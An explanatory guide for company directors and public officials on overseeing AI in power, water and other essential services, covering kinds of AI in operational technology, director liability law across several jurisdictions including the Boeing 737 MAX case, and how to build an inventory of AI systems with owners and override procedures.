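# Board oversight of AI in essential services: what directors should ask about ownership, decisions, data access, monitoring and override

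## How AI enters essential services, and what a board is there to do

An essential service is one whose interruption quickly harms public health, safety or the economy, such as power, water, transport, health care, payments or communications. The firms and assets that supply these services make up a country's critical infrastructure. For years, these industries have used software to forecast demand or flag failing pumps. Newer artificial intelligence (AI) can write, plan and act, and some firms are now moving AI closer to the equipment. In a company, the board is accountable for the results, as it is for the organisation as a whole. In a public body, this responsibility may fall to a council, a commission or a senior official.

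### Operational technology

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. It differs from office computing mainly because its failures can have physical effects that a backup can't reverse. If a payroll system fails, wages are late but staff can restore the records, whereas a failed controller at a water works can leave a valve open and drain a tank. Timing is also stricter, since a command that arrives a few seconds late may be useless. Much of the equipment is old, so an AI product often has to draw its data from machines that lack any standard format for sharing it.

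Isolation used to provide much of the protection for control systems in essential services, but it has declined over decades. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that controls moved from mechanical to digital within the past 40 years, and from isolated to internet-style networks within the past 30. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells OT security, so he has a commercial interest in raising the alarm, but the history is not in dispute.

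*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives the fullest official account of where AI fits into operational technology (OT). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 3 December 2025 with eight other bodies: the FBI, the AI security centre of the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its four principles are to understand AI, to consider whether and how to use it in OT, to set up governance and assurance, and to build in oversight and failsafe practices. The guidance is voluntary, and directors' legal duties come from elsewhere.

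The agencies place AI on the Purdue Model, which engineers use to sort industrial computers by their distance from the physical process. Level 0 is the equipment in the field and level 5 is the corporate network.

| Level | What sits there | An AI use at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and the actuators that open, close or turn things | Readings train predictive models or reveal significant deviations |
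| 1: local controllers | Small rugged computers that regulate one process or line | A lightweight model on the controller spots local anomalies or balances load |
| 2: local supervision | The screens and control software through which staff watch one process | A model picks up early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that support a whole site or region, including the archive of past readings | A model predicts which equipment will need maintenance |
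| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate computing | Language models and agents improve business workflows |

The important difference between the levels in the table is their distance from physical equipment. A wrong answer at level 4 normally reaches a person at a desk before it affects a pump, but at level 1 it may affect the pump before anyone sees it.

AI is not confined to particular levels, though. According to CISA, equipment makers increasingly build AI into their devices, some of which may need an internet connection to work. A utility can therefore acquire AI at level 1 through an ordinary replacement order that never goes to the board as an AI proposal, and a director who asks only about AI projects will miss it.

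### Predictive models, language models and agents

A board paper that refers simply to "AI" leaves out the fact that matters most for risk, which is the kind of AI.

Predictive models learn from past data, usually sensor readings, and produce a narrow output, such as tomorrow's demand or the chance that a bearing fails this month. They are the usual kind of AI at levels 0 to 3. Their errors are false alarms and misses, and engineers can count both by comparing predictions with what later happened. Their accuracy also decays as the plant, its sensors or its surroundings change and no longer match the data the model learned from. Engineers call this drift, and it happens with no visible fault.

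Large language models produce text in answer to a request in ordinary language. Their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can bring different answers. They also produce fluent statements that are false, which is a minor problem in a draft letter but dangerous in a reading that an operator relies on. (Here, "operator" always means the person on shift who runs the plant or network, never the company.) The agencies' guidance is cautious in most places, but it states plainly that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They are usually used at levels 4 and 5, on data that the firm has exported from the plant.

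An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out actions in other systems. With the other two kinds, a person or a separate piece of automation normally stands between the output and the equipment, but an agent can operate the equipment itself. Many agents run on language models, so a false statement that would otherwise only have appeared on a screen can become a command. The risk of an agent therefore depends more on what the firm has connected it to than on how capable its model is.

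Older automation, such as fixed control logic and conventional statistics, also makes decisions without a person. The guidance focuses on machine learning, language models and agents because they raise harder safety and security problems, but the agencies say firms may also apply it to the older methods.

### How far AI has reached by 2026

Nobody has a good count of AI in core operations. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of all US businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows, also from Census Bureau data, that industries of physical work, such as transportation, use AI less than knowledge industries do. Neither source separates AI used in core operations from AI used in office work such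 as marketing.

The figures for utilities come mostly from companies with a commercial interest in AI, and they vary widely. In Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026), 62% of utilities say they are deploying AI at scale in industrial operations, made up of 17% who call their deployment mature and 45% who call it broad. Cisco, which sells industrial networks, surveyed just over 175 decision-makers at firms with revenues above $100 million. Enlit reports a survey from June and July 2025 by National Grid Partners, the venture arm of the utility National Grid, in which 96% of respondents called AI a strategic priority and 4% said their company had a mature, well-funded programme. The fairer comparison is between the 17% and the 4%, since both measure maturity. The remaining gap may be due partly to a year's growth and partly to the wording of the questions, but I would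 not base a board decision on either number.

Figures on AI agents have the same problem. In an S&P Global survey, 27% of energy and utility companies said agentic AI was "fully integrated" across the organisation. More said this of generative AI (35%) than of pattern recognition (23%), although pattern recognition is older and is what plants actually use. The most likely explanation is that respondents were thinking of office tools. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), which asked about one OT function, cyber security, found much lower use, with 5.0% of respondents having agents in production and another 16.2% running a pilot or trial. Nozomi sells OT security and co-sponsored the survey.

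The sources agree more on what utilities use AI for, mainly forecasting and maintenance. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* reports that 62% of utilities use AI to forecast energy demand and 53% use it for predictive maintenance and asset monitoring. In April 2026, executives of 60 investor-owned US utilities told Deloitte that their most mature uses were inspection, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management, according to the trade magazine T&D World. However, the summary in analyst firm Verdantix's *Market Insight* on grid operations describes AI adoption in real-time autonomous control as still limited because of security, regulation and operational risk.

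That limit is moving. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) found no explicit example of generative AI in OT in the US federal reports it reviewed on the financial, energy and water sectors. The review was for a workshop that Microsoft helped to pay for. By September 2026 Lee was describing early adopters who put AI into the control loop itself, and others who were exploring agents in battery, solar and wind farms, though he gives no count. Cisco tells utilities that scaling AI "requires" a shift from workflows with a person in the loop to decisions between machines. That is a supplier's view of where its customers should go, and a board should recognise it as a proposal to remove people from decisions.

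So as of late 2026, it seems that many large utilities use AI for advice, few use it for control, and suppliers are pushing them from advice towards control.

### Why an error in a plant is different

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 3 December 2026) compares AI failures at a bank and at a utility. A model that fails at a bank may send a customer an unneeded fraud alert, while an AI-enabled control system that fails at an electric or water utility may cut off power or water. The comparison is a little unfair to banks, since a payments system can fail badly too, but it is right that the main difference is the physical harm a utility failure causes.

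Physical harm is often hard to undo. *When AI Meets the Power Grid* (Antukh, 2026), written for the US association of company directors, describes how it could happen. A board's technology committee approves a predictive maintenance model for a power station. The model has passed validation, the vendor is credible and somebody has signed the risk assessment. Six months later, the sensor data shifts to a pattern that was absent from the training data. The model starts to miss maintenance alerts, and a turbine runs past its service threshold. The scenario is hypothetical, but every step in it is ordinary, and Antukh is the chief information security officer of AboitizPower, the largest energy producer in the Philippines.

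The agencies' guidance also gives a worked example of predictive maintenance, for an industrial generator. The risk CISA lists there is that the firm replaces equipment too early. Antukh's turbine example involves the same kind of model doing the same job, but the error he describes is more expensive. If a proposal mentions only the first kind of error, its risk assessment is incomplete, and a director can see that without engineering knowledge.

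Where AI acts directly on the process, problems can escalate quickly, before the operator knows of them. When one automatic action triggers the next, a single mistake can spread through the plant and on to other services. Water companies need electricity for their pumps, telephone networks need it for their masts, and hospitals need electricity, water and telecommunications. The data centres that run AI need all three too. Pendleton and colleagues stress that AI and these services depend on each other. An outage could therefore disable the AI that staff had come to rely on to restore supply.

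### Is adoption outrunning the safeguards?

The Carnegie paper argues that essential services should add AI safeguards now, while they are still affordable. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The paper describes the same pattern with AI, but with higher stakes. It predicts that AI will gradually displace human labour, leaving fewer people able to step in or reverse course, and that repairs will become harder and more expensive once AI is built into these systems.

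The figures on safeguards also come from companies that sell them. In the survey that Nozomi Networks co-sponsored, only 11.9% of respondents had drawn up and checked a formal list of the AI decisions that could directly disturb the physical process, the safety systems or the running of the service. Just over a third had controls to protect their AI tools against manipulation, and 7.6% were very confident in those controls because they had tested them. Dragos estimates that less than 10% of the world's OT networks have any network monitoring, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*. Both companies may overstate the gaps, but even if three times as many firms had a checked list of AI decisions, or had tested their controls well enough to be very confident in them, they would still be a minority.

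The case for acting early also holds if AI adoption turns out slower than reported, because changing a control system once it is in use is expensive however many other firms have adopted AI.

The law firm A&O Shearman's *The Board's Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026), however, counts moving too slowly among the biggest risks organisations face, because new competitors may overtake them. This argument has some force for a bank or a telephone company, but very little for a water company with a local monopoly, because its customers cannot switch supplier. The water company would still miss out on better maintenance and fewer outages by waiting, but with no rivals to fear, its board can weigh that loss calmly against the risk of adopting AI.

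### What the board does and what it leaves to management

A board's job is to set limits on an AI system, appoint the people who will work within them, and demand evidence that the limits hold. It cannot and should not run the system itself. Management chooses the product, connects it, tests it, trains the staff and operates it. The law firm A&O Shearman describes the board's role similarly, as fitting AI governance to the organisation's strategy, risk appetite and resources.

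If a water company wants AI to help set its chlorine dose, the board should decide whether the software may ever change the dose without a person's approval, because a mistake could poison customers and the board answers for that. Management should decide which model to buy, where to put the sensors and at what reading the alarm sounds, since a board would make those choices badly. The board should then ask for proof that any limit it has set works, such as the record of a test in which the software was made to attempt a change beyond the limit. It gives up its own role if it accepts an assurance like "the team is comfortable with the dosing system" without seeing that proof.

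Much of the published guidance doesn't spell out this division. The agencies' document is addressed to the owners and operators of infrastructure. It lists the chief executive and the chief information security officer among those whose commitment matters, but it contains no separate task for directors. Responsibility is often just as unclear inside firms. A participant in a workshop reported by Crichton and colleagues called AI risk a "hot potato" that senior executives toss to one another. In Cisco's survey, 44% of utilities had little or no cooperation between the staff who run office computing and the staff who run OT, although AI in a plant needs both groups. When two departments each assume the other is in charge, only someone above both can settle who is responsible.

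Boards can also make AI less safe. Lee writes that boards, executives and investors are pushing adoption, and that this pressure shortens testing and weakens the scrutiny of new vendors. A board that sets a launch date therefore influences safety, even if it doesn't intend to.

### The five questions

Five questions cover the board's side of the work:

1. Who owns the system, in the sense of one named executive who answers for its results and has the power to suspend it?
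2. What may the AI decide alone, what may it do only with a person's approval, and what may it never do?
3. Which data can it read, and which equipment and other systems can it send commands to?
4. Who watches it closely enough to notice when it goes wrong, and what news of that reaches the board?
5. Can the operator on shift overrule it at once, without its cooperation, and keep the service running by other means?

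The questions are in this order because each answer depends on the ones before it. Ownership comes first because without an owner nobody is responsible for the other four answers, and they will be out of date within months. The list of permitted decisions has to come before access because a firm can only judge whether a connection is excessive once it knows what the AI is supposed to do. If the AI may only recommend a pump schedule, it does not need a connection that can start a pump. Monitoring follows both because the people who watch the AI need to know which behaviour is out of bounds and where to look for it.

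Override comes last on the list because it has to work when everything above it has failed: the owner is unavailable, someone set the wrong limits on the AI's decisions, the AI has reached a system it should not have, and the alarm came late. For the same reason, a board that inherits an AI system already in service may reasonably start with override. It can find out within a week whether the operator can switch the system off, and the answer determines how much time the board has to address the other items.

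## What the law requires of directors and senior officials

Several countries' laws make boards responsible for parts of what the five questions cover, though no country's law sets out the questions themselves. Company law applies to directors whatever technology the firm uses. Cyber security and AI statutes mostly impose duties on the firm and few on the people who run it. The firm pays its own fines, but directors who breach their own duties can face claims personally.

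### Delaware's duty of oversight

Many large US companies are Delaware corporations, and their directors owe duties under Delaware law wherever the companies operate. Delaware's courts have also done the most to define when directors are liable for harm they did not order but failed to notice. The starting point is the 1996 *Caremark* decision by the Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company cases.

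Under *Caremark*, directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any system of reporting and control, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it, so that news of problems could not reach them. In both cases, the claimant has to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough. The courts treat this failure as disloyalty to the company, so a Delaware company's charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages for it, though it can for carelessness.

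For two decades such claims mostly failed. Then, in June 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had caused a lethal outbreak of listeria. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that the court reinstated claims that the directors had failed to set up reasonable monitoring of "mission critical" issues. For an ice cream maker, that meant food safety. The court relied on six failings in the complaint:

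- The board had no committee that dealt with food safety.
- No process required management to keep the board informed about it.
- The board had no schedule for considering food safety risks.
- Management received warnings before three customers died, and the minutes contain no evidence that it passed them to the board.
- Management gave the board favourable information but left out important reports that gave a very different picture.
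- The board's records show no regular discussion of food safety.

Blue Bell's managers reported to the board on operations, but they chose whether those reports covered food safety. According to JD Supra, the court thought *Caremark* "would be a chimera" if a reporting system that depended on managers' discretion were enough for a mission-critical matter. A utility's board is in the same position if it hears about its AI only when an executive chooses to raise it.

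### What the 737 MAX's trim system could do

The Boeing case of 2021 is the closest this line of law has come to automated control. The software in that case moved physical equipment based on one sensor's reading, and the board knew very little about it. The software followed fixed rules, so it was not AI in the sense used here.

Most of what follows about the board comes from the shareholders' complaint. Vice Chancellor Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, assumed those allegations were true to decide whether the case could proceed, and no trial tested them. The account of the engineering has firmer support in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which drew on an 18-month investigation and an estimated 600,000 pages of records, although the committee's Democratic staff wrote it.

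Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines had to sit differently on the wings, which made the nose tend to rise in flight. When aerodynamic fixes failed, Boeing turned to software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS originally acted only if the aircraft had both a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and a high vertical acceleration. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing changed it to work at low speeds as well, and a high angle of attack alone became enough to activate it.

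The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, MCAS used one sensor at a time and switched sides from flight to flight. The complaint said, less exactly, that MCAS had only one sensor. If the sensor in use wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down and keep doing so unless the pilots knew how to disable it. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, had received at least 216 reports of such sensors failing since 2004. The version of MCAS on a US Air Force tanker relied on two sensors.

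Several people at Boeing saw the weakness. In 2013 engineers proposed a feature that would have detected a false reading, but managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. In December 2015 an engineer asked by email whether the aircraft was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 a test pilot found MCAS working against him, and Boeing's experts decided that pilots could handle this with ordinary techniques. Boeing concluded that the result could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but it assumed pilots would respond within four, even though one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

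The airline pilots were in a worse position, since their manuals did not explain MCAS. An alert meant to warn them when the two sensors disagreed did not work on at least 80% of the aircraft Boeing delivered. Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. A false sensor reading set off MCAS on both flights, and the crashes killed 346 passengers and crew.

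### What reached Boeing's board

Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX in August 2011 and gave the chief executive full authority to set its final specifications without further board approval. Three people at the meeting said no director asked how larger engines would affect safety. No board committee's charter mentioned airplane safety. The audit committee dealt with risk in general but concentrated on finance and production. Employees' safety concerns went to an internal review body that had no link to the board.

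After the first crash, the directors waited a week for an email from the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. In half a page, he called the fleet safe and did not mention MCAS. On 12 November the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had not told pilots about the system, and Muilenburg told the board that the article was wrong. The directors first met to discuss the subject on 23 November, in a telephone call that Boeing described as optional. There are no minutes of the call. Management's notes for it explained MCAS but presented the planned software fix as a further enhancement to a safe aircraft. Meanwhile, the FAA had estimated that, without a correction, the fleet would suffer a fatal MCAS crash every two to three years.

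At its regular December meeting, the board gave five minutes to eight "watch items", including delays in MAX deliveries, and another five to a legal memo covering the crash. In February, less than a month before the second aircraft crashed, it decided to put off any investigation of its own until the regulators had finished.

Three days after that crash, Muilenburg added safety figures to his monthly report to the board for the first time. They counted lost workdays, injuries and near misses, which measure the safety of factory staff but not of the aircraft. A page headed "AI safety" can mislead a utility's board in the same way if it only counts how many employees have taken a training course.

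### What the court decided, and how the case ended

Zurn had to decide only whether the shareholders could sue on Boeing's behalf. The claim belonged to Boeing because it concerned Boeing's losses, and a board normally decides whether its company sues. Shareholders can take over the claim only if the directors cannot judge it fairly, for example because most of them face a substantial likelihood of liability. Zurn held that the complaint met this test both for the claim that the directors had no system to report on airplane safety and for the claim that they ignored the first crash as a warning. She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to pursue them itself. She also dismissed a claim over Muilenburg's retirement pay.

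Boeing's directors argued that they had overseen safety by following the FAA's certification of the aircraft. Zurn rejected this because, on the facts alleged, the board had followed certification to find out when Boeing could build and sell the aircraft. Compliance with the regulator's rules did not amount to board oversight. If her reasoning applies to AI, a utility's directors could not rely on a vendor's certificate or a regulator's approval as proof that they had overseen an AI system.

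A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021) notes that the red flags in the ruling included media reports about the crashes, so directors could not wait for management to bring them bad news. A sensible response from one director, Arthur Collins, became evidence against the board. Five days after the second crash, he proposed devoting a whole meeting to quality and recalled that another company's board, on which he had served, began every meeting with product safety. Zurn wrote that she did not need to infer what the directors knew, because his emails directly confirmed they knew the board should have had structures for receiving and considering safety information.

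Boeing's directors settled two months after the ruling, and the court approved the terms in February 2022. The insurance trade magazine Carrier Management reported that insurers would pay Boeing $237.5 million, less up to $29.7 million for the shareholders' lawyers, and that the directors admitted no wrongdoing. The crashes had cost Boeing some $20 billion, so the settlement recovered a little over 1% of that. According to Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by the shareholders' own lawyers, Boeing also agreed to:

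- keep at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety
- separate the roles of chief executive and board chair
- require its chief safety officer to report to the board's safety committee
- appoint an ombudsperson, for five years, to whom employees could take safety concerns.

These terms would suit a utility's board quite well, and they cost very little compared with the accident.

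### Does the oversight duty extend to AI?

Commentators say the board's duty of oversight extends to AI, but this is their inference, and no court has held it in these cases. Bochman, in *AI Guardrails #5*, a brief for water utility boards from the engineering firm West Yost, writes that the duty "plausibly extends" to AI and that the reasoning on aircraft safety could carry over to water. The inference is strongest where AI can affect the safety of the service, and weaker for a billing assistant. Safe water is mission-critical to a water company, so the board must monitor it whether a person or a model sets the chlorine dose.

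By contrast, in 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company, after hackers used its product to get into customers' networks. The plaintiffs alleged that the full board had not discussed cyber security for about two years before the attack. The court accepted that cyber security was critical to the company but found no breach of a legal requirement and no bad faith. A case about a poor AI decision that broke no safety rule would be closer to the SolarWinds case than to the Boeing case.

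Even judges who allow *Caremark* claims describe them as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. A director who makes an honest attempt to set up reporting on AI, and then reads the reports, is very unlikely to be liable, even if the system later fails. The duty therefore sets a low minimum, and it bears mainly on the fourth of the five questions, about who monitors the AI and what reaches the board. A board that receives excellent reports can give an AI system far too much power without breaching the duty.

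### The European Union's cyber security directive

The EU is more direct about what boards must do. Its second Network and Information Security Directive (NIS2) covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, along with some smaller ones. Article 20 requires member states to ensure that the management bodies of these organisations approve the cyber security measures, oversee their implementation and can be held liable if the organisation breaches its duties. Members of those bodies must also take training.

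Article 21 of the directive lists the measures that the board approves, including access control, supply chain security, incident handling, backups and ways of checking whether the measures work. The directive has no separate rules for AI, but these measures must also protect any AI system connected to a plant's network. So an EU board that cannot say which systems its AI can reach probably cannot show that it has properly approved and overseen the firm's access controls.

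NIS2 is a directive, so liability depends on the law each country passes to implement it. Countries had until 17 October 2024 to do this, and many missed the deadline. For organisations in the higher of the directive's two categories, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. As a last resort, authorities can seek to have a chief executive temporarily banned from managing the firm. Banks and many payment firms follow a separate regulation, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which since January 2025 has made their management bodies ultimately responsible for technology risk.

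NIS2 is much less help with the second question, what the AI may decide. For example, a model that chooses a bad pump schedule using only its authorised access may not breach any security measure.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act addresses decisions and override, but it places its duties on organisations, not their directors. Its strictest ordinary rules apply to "high-risk" AI. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. That entry does not include payments, railways or hospitals, though other parts of the Act cover some medical and transport equipment.

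Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the meaning of "safety component". The Act's definition, as adopted in 2024, covers a component whose failure endangers people or property. Its explanatory text is narrower and describes systems that protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function, such as those that monitor water pressure. A model that sets a chlorine dose seems to fit the definition, because an error could poison people. A lawyer could still argue that it falls outside the explanatory text, because dosing is part of how the works functions. A board should ask for a written opinion on this before it accepts that a system is not high-risk. Demand forecasting will usually fall outside both the definition and the explanatory text.

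Article 14 binds the provider, the organisation that develops the system or puts its name on it. The provider must design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily), disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. A utility that builds its own model is both provider and user, so it has these duties too.

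Article 26 binds the deployer, which for a bought-in system is the utility itself. It must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
- monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a risk, and tell the provider and the authorities
- keep the automatic logs that are under its control for at least six months.

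The word "authority" matters most for a board. An operator who needs a manager's permission to overrule the AI arguably lacks that authority. A deployer that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The Digital Omnibus, an EU law that amends the AI Act, postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review (July 2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that it took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Several guides for directors, including Bochman's brief, still give August 2026, so a board relying on them would wrongly conclude that the duties already apply.

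The Act as adopted in 2024 also exempted most high-risk systems already in service when the rules began, unless their design later changed significantly. Installing a system early to gain this exemption would be a poor decision for equipment that lasts decades, because the first major upgrade may bring the system under the rules, and a stop function is much harder to add by then. Bochman expects global suppliers to build the EU's requirements into all their products. If he is right, utilities outside Europe will be able to ask for the same features even if their own law does not require them.

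### The United Kingdom

Britain has no general AI statute. A&O Shearman describes a light-touch regime in which each sector's regulator enforces its own requirements under broad principles. The Companies Act 2006 requires directors to promote the company's success, exercise independent judgement, and use reasonable care, skill and diligence. Legal 500's *AI In The Boardroom* (2026) states that AI neither adds to nor changes directors' duties, but does change what directors must do to meet them. The article recommends that boards keep a veto over AI wherever it poses significant safety risks.

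The British standard of care is higher than Delaware's, at least on paper, because a director can breach it through carelessness alone. But directors owe this duty to the company, so a household that loses its water supply cannot sue a director under it. The company's board decides whether to bring a claim, and shareholders need a court's permission to bring one on the company's behalf.

Directors of a physical service face a greater risk of personal liability under health and safety law. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires an employer to protect the public as well as its staff, as far as is reasonably practicable. If the company commits an offence with a director's consent or connivance, or because of a director's neglect, that director commits the offence too. The Act applies whatever caused the danger, so a director who approved an AI controller and ignored warnings about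 it could face prosecution. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 also impose security duties on operators of essential services, but these fall on the organisation. Senior managers in banks have further personal responsibilities under separate rules.

### Australia

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 requires boards to sign a risk management document. Under the Act, the organisations responsible for many kinds of critical asset, including electricity, gas, water and certain hospitals, must keep a written risk management programme that identifies hazards to the asset and reduces them as far as is reasonably practicable. The 2023 rules made under the Act name cyber security, personnel, supply chain, and physical and natural hazards. They do not single out AI, but an AI system that could interrupt supply is hard to leave out of a programme that covers cyber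 and supply chain hazards.

The organisation must report on the programme to the government within 90 days of the end of each financial year, and its board, council or other governing body must approve the report. Before approving it, a director can ask whether the programme covers the AI now connected to the plant. Since late 2024 the regulator has been able to order an organisation to correct a seriously deficient programme. Directors of Australian companies also owe a general duty of care and diligence under the Corporations Act 2001.

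### Montana's law on AI-controlled infrastructure

In the United States, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) mainly limits the power of state and local government to restrict the private use of computing. Any restriction must be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. When a "critical" AI system controls a critical infrastructure facility in whole or in part, the Act also requires the organisation using the AI to have a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

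Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) imposes a weak duty. The organisation develops its risk policy "after deploying the system", so the AI can be running the plant before anyone has written down its risks. A plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance. The act sets no deadline or penalty and does not mention directors. It also misnumbers an international AI standard, citing ISO/IEC 4200 instead of 42001.

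The act's scope is also uncertain. AI is "critical" if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but the act never defines "consequential decision". It excludes AI used for narrow procedural tasks, for preparatory work and for spotting deviations from earlier decisions, much as the EU's AI Act does for some uses in Annex III. It also excludes cyber security and networking tools, and chatbots with an acceptable use policy. A controller that opens valves ought to be covered, but a utility could argue that each small adjustment is a narrow procedural task.

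MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) reports that the bill originally would have required the ability to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. An earlier draft from the Montana Legislature (2025) also called for a fallback mechanism, reviewed and tested yearly, so that the facility could keep running without the AI. Lawmakers removed all of this before the governor signed the act on 16 April 2025. Those clauses would have made override, the subject of the fifth question, a legal requirement. A board in any state could still adopt them as its own policy.

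At the time, MultiState knew of only one other explicit right-to-compute proposal, a constitutional amendment in New Hampshire. State law on AI changes quickly, so a utility with plants in several states should have its lawyers check each state's rules every year.

### Public bodies

Many essential services belong to cities, counties or national governments, and much of the law above does not cover the people in charge of them. A city council that runs a waterworks has no shareholders to bring a *Caremark* claim. NIS2 leaves the liability of public servants and elected officials to national law. The AI Act applies to public bodies that use high-risk AI, and the Australian scheme applies to public bodies responsible for a covered asset, but the duty falls on the body, not the official. A senior official's personal duties therefore depend mostly on the statute that created the body and on the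 ordinary law of public office. Bochman addresses his advice to city councils as well as company boards.

### The duties by jurisdiction

| Jurisdiction and law | Who is bound | Which question it touches | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware: *Caremark* and later cases | Directors of Delaware corporations | Who watches, and what reaches the board | Since 1996; stricter on mission-critical risks since June 2019 |
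| EU: NIS2, Article 20 | Management bodies of covered organisations | What the AI can reach; who watches | National laws due by 17 October 2024, many of them late |
| EU: AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI | What the AI may decide; override | 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure |
| EU: AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk AI | Who watches; override | 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure |
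| UK: Companies Act 2006 | Company directors | All five, in general terms | General duty of care since October 2007 |
| UK: Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 | Employers, and directors whose consent, connivance or neglect leads to an offence | All five, where safety is at risk | Since the 1970s |
| Australia: Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 | Organisations responsible for covered assets; the governing body approves the yearly report | What the AI can reach; who watches | Risk programme rules since February 2023 |
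| Montana: Right to Compute Act | Organisations whose critical AI controls critical infrastructure | None directly; requires a general risk policy | 16 April 2025 |

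## Who owns the system

A board can't name an owner for an AI system it doesn't know about, so it first needs a list of the systems in use. CISA and its partner agencies tell firms to inventory the AI components in their operational technology and any other components that rely on them. Firms need to list both because, for example, a demand forecast may feed the spreadsheet someone uses to order chlorine, and turning off the forecast would also stop the orders.

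### Building the inventory

A list of AI projects leaves out AI inside purchased equipment, AI that a vendor switched on in an update, and AI tools that staff use without approval.

For purchased equipment, the best starting point is the maintenance department's existing register. The firm writes to the supplier of every item that runs software and asks whether the item contains AI, what the AI does and whether it is switched on. It should also ask for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product's software. That list isn't enough by itself, because CISA notes that its minimum contents are the same for AI as for any other software. It may name a machine-learning library without describing what the model does. New purchases are easier, because the purchasing department can hold the order until the supplier answers the same questions.

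Updates need a different check because a controller with no active AI when the firm bought it may have some a year later. Whoever approves updates should read the vendor's release notes for new AI features and compare the settings before and after installation. Network logs also help, and if a pump controller starts contacting an outside address after an update, someone should call the vendor.

Unapproved tools are harder to find. An engineer may paste control logic into a public chatbot to diagnose a fault, or a shift supervisor may rely on a forecasting script that a former colleague wrote. Logs and expense claims will reveal some of this, but the quickest method is to ask staff and promise not to punish anyone for what they report by a given date. Threatening discipline instead will make the list shorter and less accurate.

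A large utility has thousands of devices, so a complete inventory could take more than a year. The inventory should start with AI that can send commands to equipment, then cover AI whose advice operators act on, and end with office tools.

CISA doesn't prescribe what each entry should contain. A board is likely to need the fields below, which are filled in for an invented water company that replaced some pump controllers.

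| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System and location | Speed controllers on four pumps at Hill Road booster station (level 1) |
| What the AI does | A predictive model adjusts pump speed to save electricity |
| How it arrived | Came with replacement controllers in March 2025, switched off; a vendor update turned it on in June 2026 |
| Maker, version and host | Controller manufacturer; model version 3.2; runs on the controller |
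| What it can read and command | Reads pressure, flow and motor current; sets pump speed |
| What relies on it | Night pumping schedule; electricity budget |
| Who can change the model | The vendor, remotely |
| Who runs it | Control room shift team |
| Accountable owner | Director of operations; the head of network control deputises |
| How to take it out of use | Operator selects fixed speed at the local panel; last tried: never |
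| Last checked | 14 September 2026, by the site engineer |

This entry is more useful to a director than one with "yes" in every box, because it records problems to ask about. An update gave the AI control of the pumps without any decision by the company, and the vendor can change the system again from outside. Nobody has ever tried to take it out of use.

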